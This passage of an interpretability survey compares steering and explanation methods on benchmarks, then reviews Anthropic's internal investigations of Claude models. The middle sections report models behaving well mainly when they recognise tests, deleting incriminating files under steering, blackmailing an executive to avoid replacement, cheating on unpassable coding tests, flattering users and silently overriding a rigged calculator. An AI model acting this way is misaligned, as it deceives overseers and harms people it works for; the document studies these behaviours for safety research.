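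They compared SAEs, linear probes and steering vectors with two lenses. The *logit lens* applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest, and the *tuned lens* adds a learned correction. To steer with a lens, they raised the topic word's score and converted the scores back into an activation. The two lenses did best among these methods, succeeding about 50 to 60% of the time while coherence stayed near normal. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

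The lenses had an advantage in this test because the intervention promotes a word and the test then checks whether that word appears. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make the model answer in French, and prompting did far better than the other methods at that goal. The probes classified their training and test sentences perfectly but steered poorly, probably because they had learned accidental differences between the sentences. Bad labels hurt the SAEs' results. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes stood for beans.

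Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and had a language model write examples of each. In the detection test, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it. In the steering test, Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters answer ordinary requests while a method pushes them towards the concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

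These were the average scores at launch:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
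| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing an SAE feature that was better at detection also did not improve steering. Later layers may hardly use a direction that reveals a concept, so performance on one task is not a reliable guide to performance on the other.

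The SAE's steering score of 0.165 may mean that the method did almost nothing. A later paper, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), reports scores of about 0.16 to 0.17 for three models with no steering. The comparison is rough because the later paper used only 50 concepts.

### How the formula affects the ranking

The harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings c, r and q is

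3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/q)

and the score is 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose that method A gives one answer with ratings (2, 1, 2) and another with ratings (0, 2, 2), which ignores the concept. Method B gives two answers with ratings (1, 1, 2).

| Way of combining the ratings | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of all ratings | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Harmonic mean of each answer, then the average | 0.75 | 1.20 |
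| Average of each rating, then the harmonic mean | 1.38 | 1.20 |

AxBench uses the second formula, which ranks B first, while the other two rank A first. The second formula suits a user who needs the concept in every answer. Someone who would rather have a good answer without the concept than a mediocre one with it would be better off with A.

The choice of formula also affects how real methods rank. In tests by Yang and colleagues on the smaller Gemma model, prompting raised the ordinary mean of the three ratings by 0.28, while A-PSR, which uses trained vectors at every layer, raised it by 0.25. But A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's score because it gets the concept into more answers, and an answer without the concept scores zero.

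Setting a minimum standard for quality can also change the result. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* required higher relevance and fluency ratings, a gap between methods in improvement over the unsteered model shrank from 186 to 46 percentage points. Two methods' averages rose under the strictest standard, but only because the concepts they handled badly were no longer counted.

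### Methods that caught up with prompting

Several later methods raised the steering scores on AxBench. The figures below, which Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, collected or measured, are for layer 20 or, for A-PSR, all layers:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
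| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS trains a vector to make the model prefer answers with the concept when it pushes one way and answers without it when it pushes the other way. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. A-PSR learns from prompting itself. Heyman and Vandeputte recorded how a steering prompt changes the model's activations, and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They then trained a vector v, a detector w and an offset b at each layer to imitate these changes:

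h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

A-PSR has the highest score recorded on the standard test and reverses the result from the benchmark's launch. Its lead is 19% on the smaller model, with a noticeable loss of relevance, but only 4% on the larger one.

Prompting still does better in the broader comparison of side effects by Yang's group, where A-PSR had an average loss of 0.11 to 0.12 with each side effect scaled to its range. AxBench, however, mainly tests adding a concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also tested suppression, where the model has to avoid a concept. Attacks that persuaded the model to ignore its instructions defeated prompting but not RePS. A developer who expects users to work against an instruction therefore has a reason to steer activations, even if prompting scores higher in ordinary use.

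### Why sparse autoencoders score differently

SAEs did badly at steering in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got them close to AxBench's LoRA score on the 9-billion-parameter model. They replaced the automatic feature labels with tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They looked for features whose activity predicted these tags and, after some filtering, kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. Prompting also improved with these simpler labels and still scored higher than the SAEs.

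This supports what Wu and colleagues had conceded in AxBench, that poor labels were partly to blame. But AxBench starts with a list of concepts and needs a feature for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the concepts for which a good feature existed. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept a user wants.

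Labels can't explain the poor result in MIB, because the benchmark used a program trained to select the SAE features that gave the best swaps. The cause must be the features themselves or the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Whether SAEs "work" therefore depends on whether the task is to find a given variable, steer towards a given concept or discover concepts nobody has listed. None of these benchmarks measures the discovery of unlisted concepts, which is the main advantage of SAEs over probes.

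### Can a language model judge the answers?

Bhalla's group had people rate 100 outputs from each model for coherence. The correlation with the automatic ratings was highest for Llama 3, at 0.94, and was 0.71 for GPT-2 small. This is good agreement on coherence, but the comparison didn't test whether a judge recognises concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly matched the concept but still got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students gave some higher ratings than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method.

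An error that affects all methods equally would lower the scores without changing the ranking, but a judge biased toward one method's style would change the ranking, and more data wouldn't help. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which introduces a steering method called FLAS, acknowledges that the judge may have systematic biases and offers statistical tests across concepts. Those tests can show that a difference is not due to chance, but they can't rule out judge bias, because the same bias would be present in every concept.

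### Are the tasks too simple?

Counting words scored 0.914 on AxBench's detection test, almost as much as prompting, so much of the test doesn't require understanding the text. The test also includes harder negative examples, in which a related word appears in another sense. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a model that answers questions about activations was tested on ten of the concepts and scored 0.877 on all examples but 0.756 on the hard ones.

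MIB's tasks mostly have short, fixed answers. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many studies of this kind have models predict a single next token, while people use models to write long texts. Mueller and colleagues added multiple-choice and science questions that researchers had hardly studied, so that methods could not all specialise in IOI. Bhalla and colleagues defend easy tasks by treating scores on them as a kind of upper bound, since a method that can't make a model mention coffee is unlikely to make it honest. This is a good defence of the negative results, but passing an easy task doesn't show that a method would work on a harder one.

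### Do the scores reward control instead of correctness?

When AxBench launched, prompting got the best steering score without explaining anything about the model's internals, so the score can't measure how well a method explains a model. AxBench is a fair comparison of ways to control models, which is how its designers present it. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is evidence that an insight reflects how the model really behaves, because succeeding in practice is harder than telling a plausible story.

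A steering score alone does not measure how close a method's activations are to those produced by prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations under each steering method with those under prompting, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model steered towards flattery. From layer 10 onwards, the activations under A-PSR were closer to the prompted ones than those under a paraphrase of the prompt were. The methods that add a vector at one layer also changed the model's behaviour, but they moved the activations at that layer further from the prompted ones.

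MIB's circuit scores, especially CMD, are closer to a test of correctness, but they still depend on the replacement values and the prompts. As a check, Mueller and colleagues included an InterpBench model whose circuit is known. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, while exact patching did so 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Do methods improve only on the benchmark?

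MIB keeps part of its test data private, and the private IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. AxBench chooses the steering strength on half of the requests and scores each method on the other half. Researchers can still tailor methods to the particular models and kinds of text that these benchmarks use.

A method that scores well in English does not always do as well in other languages. When Yang's group moved from English to four other languages, FLAS's average gain on the concept rating fell from 1.06 to 0.47, while A-PSR's gain stayed at about 1.3 and prompting's rose slightly from 0.96 to 1.03.

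The baselines also need tuning. On the smaller Gemma model, LoRA scored 0.641 when AxBench came out and 0.793 after training with the RePS objective. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA, higher than A-PSR's 0.871. That paper tuned its settings in its own way, so these two figures don't establish which method is better. But a claim to have beaten LoRA means little unless we know how well LoRA was tuned.

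## Interventions in investigations of production models

Before a company releases a model, it may want to know whether the model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. No benchmark provides known correct answers to questions like this. Anthropic has tried to answer some of them by changing the internals of its own Claude models, and has published results in papers and in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models.

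### Steering against evaluation awareness

During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, often said that the situation seemed to be a test. In 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence, it said this more than 80% of the time and never did the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

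The researchers picked 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the idea of being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for two contrasting prompts, for example one that announces a fictional scenario and one that announces a real one. They then steered the model away from each direction at every token:

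| Test | Remarks about being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, all 14 directions reduced the remarks about testing. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random SAE features with vectors of the same length. This reduced the remarks less and caused no misaligned actions, so the effect of the chosen features isn't just damage from strong steering. The control is a weaker comparison for the prompt differences, because their lengths varied.

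In one published example, a model steered with a prompt difference deleted incriminating files that it had refused to delete without steering. Its original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't say so. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning first, which is unusual even when the unsteered model misbehaves, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened its reasoning.

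The chosen directions might also mix the idea of a test with that of good conduct. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to be about ethics. But two of the features have the labels "Rationalism and AI safety" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God", which are fairly close to moral subjects.

To find out whether the directions also matter in ordinary runs, the researchers collected 1,000 unsteered runs from an earlier version of the model. They then checked whether four SAE features that had become more active on such tests during training could be used to predict which runs would go wrong. The features' activity predicted this slightly better than chance, even among runs in which the model never mentioned a test. This is a second kind of evidence for the same conclusion, but it is weak, since most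 of the variation between runs must have had other causes.

The earlier version also reacted more strongly to steering, and in some cases, unlike the released version, it misbehaved more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and that later training also improved its behaviour in other ways. The dependence on recognising tests need not involve strategic deception, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

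Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. Steering Claude Opus 4.6 against evaluation awareness made it modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and had limited effects elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt. thezvi remarks that it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

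The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The findings are fairly consistent, although Anthropic obtained all of them with much the same method.

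### Emotion concepts and misbehaviour

Language models often write as if they were pleased, worried or frustrated. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated whether representations of emotions affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions that the story never names. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the dose, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

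In the first steering experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that described an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities started with equal scores, the model would choose the steered one 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well the emotion vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences without steering (r = 0.85).

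Their best-known result concerns blackmail. In a fictional company, an AI assistant reads emails which reveal that a new system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers steered with a vector 5% as long as a typical residual stream vector:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
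| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The experiment used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The percentages therefore don't describe the released version. They do show a large causal effect, which depends on the emotion vector used, since adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common.

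The rate of blackmail can be a misleading measure of good behaviour. It rose when the model was steered slightly toward anger and fell when the steering was stronger, but the strongly steered model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

Steering with "desperate" and "calm" had similar effects on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, where the model could either admit this or cheat. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as Sofroniew and colleagues went from steering away from "desperate" to steering towards it. In one example of cheating with added desperation, the model's text showed no emotion, so a reader would have had no warning.

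To check whether these vectors matter without steering, the researchers compared six versions of the blackmail scenario. The versions that led to more blackmail also had more activity on the "desperate" vector and less on the "calm" vector. But six versions are few, and a more threatening scenario could increase both desperation and blackmail without one causing the other. The evidence that the vectors usually cause blackmail is therefore much weaker than the steering evidence that they can.

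The researchers call such patterns "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything. Steering towards pleasant emotions can also make a model's behaviour worse. In Sonnet 4.5, adding the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to flatter users and agree with them inappropriately. In Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them.

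### Natural language autoencoders in the Opus 4.6 audit

Many of the details in the explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are false, so their value in an audit depends on whether investigators can check them. Investigators could do so in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, when early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations referred to the language the model would switch to long before the answer began. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Across five conversations in which the model switched languages, the explanations hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

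This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found data of this kind. This is the best confirmed of the audit's published findings, because the evidence came from outside the model and didn't depend on interpreting its activations.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs supported this account, showing that the model drew on both numbers when it answered, but more strongly on its own. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers don't think it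 had planned to deceive anyone. The graphs confirm where the number came from, but the evidence for this reading of the model's intentions still comes only from the NLA.

The researchers also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as "aware" if any explanation referred to an evaluation. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), 16% of responses counted as aware on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. On the destructive-actions test, the model never said that it suspected a test.

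These percentages don't measure how often the model thinks it is being tested. With 50 explanations per response, rare mistakes add up. If 0.1% of explanations wrongly mentioned an evaluation, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would be counted as showing awareness (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The method can also miss awareness, as in the blackmail test, where it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. One explanation that counted as awareness, "consistent with swebench task format", may show only that the model recognised a familiar type of text.

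Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente's group checked whether the measure changed when it should:

- It was usually higher on evaluations than in real use. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never mentioned being tested.
- Steering towards evaluation awareness raised it on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it.
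- Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered it or left it the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering check is not fully independent, because the researchers added a vector for "testing" to the same activations that the NLA then described. The explanations could therefore mention testing even if the model made no use of the vector. The realism check doesn't have this problem, because it changes only the prompt. Together, the checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, as the researchers recommend.

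They also tested NLAs on a benchmark with a known answer, the model that Marks's group had trained to exploit the quirks of its scorer. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with NLAs identified the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of its attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. SAEs didn't reliably help. But the NLA had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its explanations may have drawn on information about the quirks in its own weights rather than in the activations. This doesn't make the tool less useful, because Anthropic would also start from a copy when auditing a real model, but it makes an explanation weaker evidence about any particular activation. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

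### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, a much cheaper tool than an NLA, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July. For each layer l, they measure how a small change in the residual stream at one token t affects the final stream at that token and every later token t′, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

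J₍ₗ₎ = average of ∂h₍final, t′₎ / ∂h₍ₗ, t₎

Apart from rescaling, the score for each word is then U J₍ₗ₎h₍ₗ₎, where U is the model's usual readout matrix. The logit lens leaves out J₍ₗ₎, which amounts to assuming that early layers use the same directions as the last one. Averaging over prompts removes effects that depend on the context. For example, a direction that raises the score of "Spanish" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half has an average effect of 0, while a direction that raises the score by 1 in every context keeps its effect of 1.

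Each word thus has its own direction at each layer. If an activation has a value of 4 along "Spanish" and 1 along "French", researchers can swap the two values and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. They can also remove the activation's components along these directions. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these components, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. In an example from Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an intervention disrupted a model's ability to report a fact about Spanish and reason with it, but not its automatic use of the fact in processing language. The researchers compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for report and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

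During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour. This supports the earlier finding about evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 because the researchers chose the directions in a different way, but the same company did both studies and used the same kind of intervention.

A training experiment more directly tested the theory that a model reasons with representations of things it might say. If the theory is right, changing what a model would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations improved, although they hadn't trained that behaviour. Words such as "honest" now appeared in the lens, and removing the representations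 of these words undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence than a plausible readout because the theory predicted a change that might not have occurred.

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight, including positions with very noisy gradients. The new version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each and learns how much weight to give it, which in practice mostly discards the bad clusters. It also changes how the gradients are computed and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

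Outside researchers have had mixed results. Anthropic published commentaries on the July paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and by Neel Nanda, whose commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data and several other changes didn't reverse the result. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models, so the J-lens may still work in Claude, but the failure is evidence against the idea that correcting for changes between layers always improves the readout.

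### Incidents and outside checks

Newer system cards also use internal evidence to interpret misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports signs in the model's activations that it represents its reckless actions as transgressions. If so, ignorance of the rules doesn't explain those actions. But reading the activations doesn't show whether this representation makes such actions less likely, more likely or neither. Intervening on the representation could help to find out.

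In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the stated reason was models' behavior rather than a discovery about their internals.

All of these investigations studied Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, and Anthropic has released code and trained NLAs for this purpose. Replicating a result on an open model shows that the method can work, but it does not confirm the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests.

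The researchers also made choices that favour visible effects. For Sonnet 4.5, they adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the text coherent, and they found some of the SAE features by inspecting runs in which the model had mentioned a test. For the blackmail study, they needed a version of the model that would sometimes blackmail. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether an effect exists, but they make its size hard to interpret. An outside team with access to the weights could estimate it better by fixing the directions, strengths and scenarios before running any experiments.

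## Reviews of research practice, user studies and proposed standards

In May 2026, Lin and Liu reviewed how ten well-known papers get from an intervention to a conclusion. The ten included the original IOI study, the application of DAS to Alpaca and the paper on the subspace illusion. None had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims.

### Validating a mechanism and identifying it

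Lin and Liu's complaint rests on a distinction between validation and identification. Researchers *validate* a proposed mechanism when they intervene and get the effect it predicts. To *identify* the mechanism, they also need reasons to think that a different mechanism would not have produced the same effect. Those reasons are assumptions, and a high score doesn't test them:

| Method | Usual evidence | What the researcher also has to assume |
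|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Size of the effect on the output | The patch works through the normal pathway, and the circuit leaves nothing out |
| Steering with SAE features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own units and don't split into simpler ones |
| DAS | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real variable, not an artefact of the optimisation |
| Probing followed by ablation | Change in behaviour after the ablation | The concept is in the ablated part, and the ablation removes all of it |

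Their proposal is modeled on economics. Suppose people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't. An economist who credits the course has to explain why the two groups would otherwise have earned the same, since more ambitious people may have signed up. Interpretability researchers avoid this problem because they compare the same network before and after a change, but they still have to worry about what else the change did inside the network.

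### How the audit worked

Lin and Liu coded each of the ten papers on four questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give the basis for it? | 2 made an explicit claim without a basis, 8 implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
| Is there a test that could have refuted the claim? | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no |
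| Does a validation score stand in for a statement of assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

The two papers that kept validation and identification separate both studied how methods fail. One examined the subspace illusion, and the other the reliability of causal probing.

Some of the verdicts look harsh. Lin and Liu coded the IOI study as having no test that could refute its claim, but Wang and colleagues had searched for sets of heads whose removal would show that their circuit was incomplete, and they reported one. Completeness is the first assumption that Lin and Liu wanted the study to list. Lin and Liu also write that the study patched 10 attention heads, although the circuit has 26. Only one person coded these ten papers, but the evidence for each verdict is public, so others can dispute it.

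In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. However, the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method. An abstract would rarely mention such a section, so this result is very weak evidence about the main texts. The finding depends mainly on the ten papers whose main text Lin and Liu searched.

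The coders also disagreed a lot. Lin and Liu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The reported κ of 0.26 implies that they would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance. For the other three questions, κ was between 0.43 and 0.56. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague, since the coders differed over whether ordinary remarks about limitations counted as disclosure. When another person recoded the 30 papers, their agreement with the settled labels for disclosure was close to chance (κ = 0.08).

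Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of 30 papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. The stricter count included all six SAE papers and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made researchers who use patching more careful. With so few papers in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference.

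The researchers picked the papers by hand and acknowledge that their counts can't show how common the problem is in the field. The audit does support the more modest claim that several of the field's most influential papers left readers to work out the assumptions.

### Do explanations and steering help people?

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person who needs it. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance on the tasks a model supports. They also note that an accurate explanation may be impossible for its audience to understand.

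Research on whether people benefit from steering has barely begun. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, knew of only two earlier studies that measured its effects on users. One had 12 participants and mainly tested the usability of a tool for exploring concepts in language models. In the other, 190 people rated texts from a model steered towards various emotions. The raters noticed the intended emotions, but the text became less coherent when the steering exceeded a certain strength. Neither study tested whether steering helped people make better decisions.

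Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers two problems to debug in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first, words visible in an image misled the model about what the image showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's guess about the person's job towards lower-status professions. The participants used a tool that split the activations into SAE features and ranked them by their estimated contribution to the answer. They first had to work from this ranking alone. Then they got a slider for each feature, which changed its activation a to

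a′ = a(1 + m)

so m = −1 removed the feature and m = 1 doubled it.

| | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the answer by steering | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

In three of the 16 cases, a participant corrected the answer without identifying the feature responsible. One participant hadn't recognised that the text was the problem and kept adjusting features until the answer was right on the fourth attempt. These cases show that people can control a model's answer without explaining its error, though the evidence is from a very small sample.

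Steering seemed to change how the participants reasoned. With the ranking alone, they could only guess which features mattered. Once they had the sliders, all eight tested at least one guess by changing a feature, and six said they trusted what they had seen the model do. One participant called the correction "a proof for the hypothesis", which is too strong, because removing a feature can also correct an answer by disturbing something else. But five participants, including this one, mentioned limits of their causal conclusions without being asked. Only one participant understood that the sliders multiplied activations. Four thought they were adjusting weights, and one thought of it as fine-tuning.

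Seven participants relied on suppressing suspicious features, while only two tried strengthening the right ones. Labarta and colleagues suspect the tool encouraged this because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

The study had no comparison group, and steering always came after the ranking, so practice could explain some of the change in reasoning. Participants always did the gender problem second, which may be why it took fewer attempts. Both problems were visible in the images, and the tool showed the correct labels. Since everyone succeeded, the study couldn't have distinguished a good tool from a mediocre one. Three participants pointed out that correcting one image doesn't correct the model.

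Asking participants to predict how the model would classify new images would have tested their understanding better. The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues was closer to realistic debugging, but it involved only four teams.

### Applying three standards to one circuit

Several groups have proposed standards for judging interpretability claims. Barez and colleagues set out a framework with five dimensions of evaluation and a protocol that combines them. The measures in their survey include scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity.

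Lin and Liu propose disclosure requirements for authors. The abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. The main text should number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. For every core assumption, authors should run a test, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. Papers that make no causal claim are exempt, so authors could avoid the work by using weaker wording. Weaker wording would still be an improvement if readers then took the claims less strongly.

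Orgad and colleagues ask whether a finding leads people to do something useful that they wouldn't otherwise have done. They object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other. They think a method for changing a model should also be compared with prompting and fine-tuning. They also want evidence that the method's effects are specific, that it works in other settings, and that the explanation is faithful.

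Imagine that a team claims to have found 12 attention heads that make a model refuse harmless questions about medicines. The model refuses 40% of these questions. When the team sets the heads' outputs to zero, it refuses only 10%, while zeroing 12 random heads lowers the rate by just one percentage point. Zeroing the 12 chosen heads also makes the model refuse 10 percentage points fewer dangerous requests. On the survey's formulas, the heads score

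necessity = 1 − 10/40 = 0.75

specificity = 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75

Both scores are fairly good, and the comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that arbitrary damage of this size would have had the same effect.

Under the disclosure norm, the team would also have to state its assumption that zeroing the heads changes the refusals only by removing what those heads normally contribute. The team could test this by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over similar questions about food. If the model then still refuses 30% of the questions about medicines, necessity falls to 0.25, and much of the original effect may have come from feeding later layers an abnormal input. Barez and colleagues' scores can also reveal this, but only if someone thinks to calculate them with different replacement values, which is more likely when the assumption is written down.

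Orgad and colleagues would ask whether the discovery helps anyone reduce the refusals. If adding one sentence to the prompt lowers the refusal rate from 40% to 8% and the model still refuses dangerous requests, nobody needs to remove the heads, though the team's account of them could still be correct. A company might reasonably remove the heads if that worked better than prompting and fine-tuning, even if the team was wrong about what they compute.

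Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also demand that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a neuron that affects whether a translation uses a masculine word. If every doctor in the training examples is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell from those examples whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Similarly, the 12 heads might respond to drug names or to questions about doses. These two explanations predict different refusal behavior on a question about the history of aspirin, so the team should commit to a prediction before running the model on such questions. For a claim about what components represent, I would put more weight on a few successful predictions of this kind than on a more precise measurement of necessity.

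None of these standards has been widely adopted. Orgad and colleagues say the field lacks agreed standards, and Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that its standards were still evolving. Barez also co-wrote Orgad's and Lee's papers, so the similar demands in these three works are not independent evidence of a consensus. Lin and Liu want the main machine-learning conferences to add their requirements to submission checklists, but recognise that authors might respond with boilerplate.

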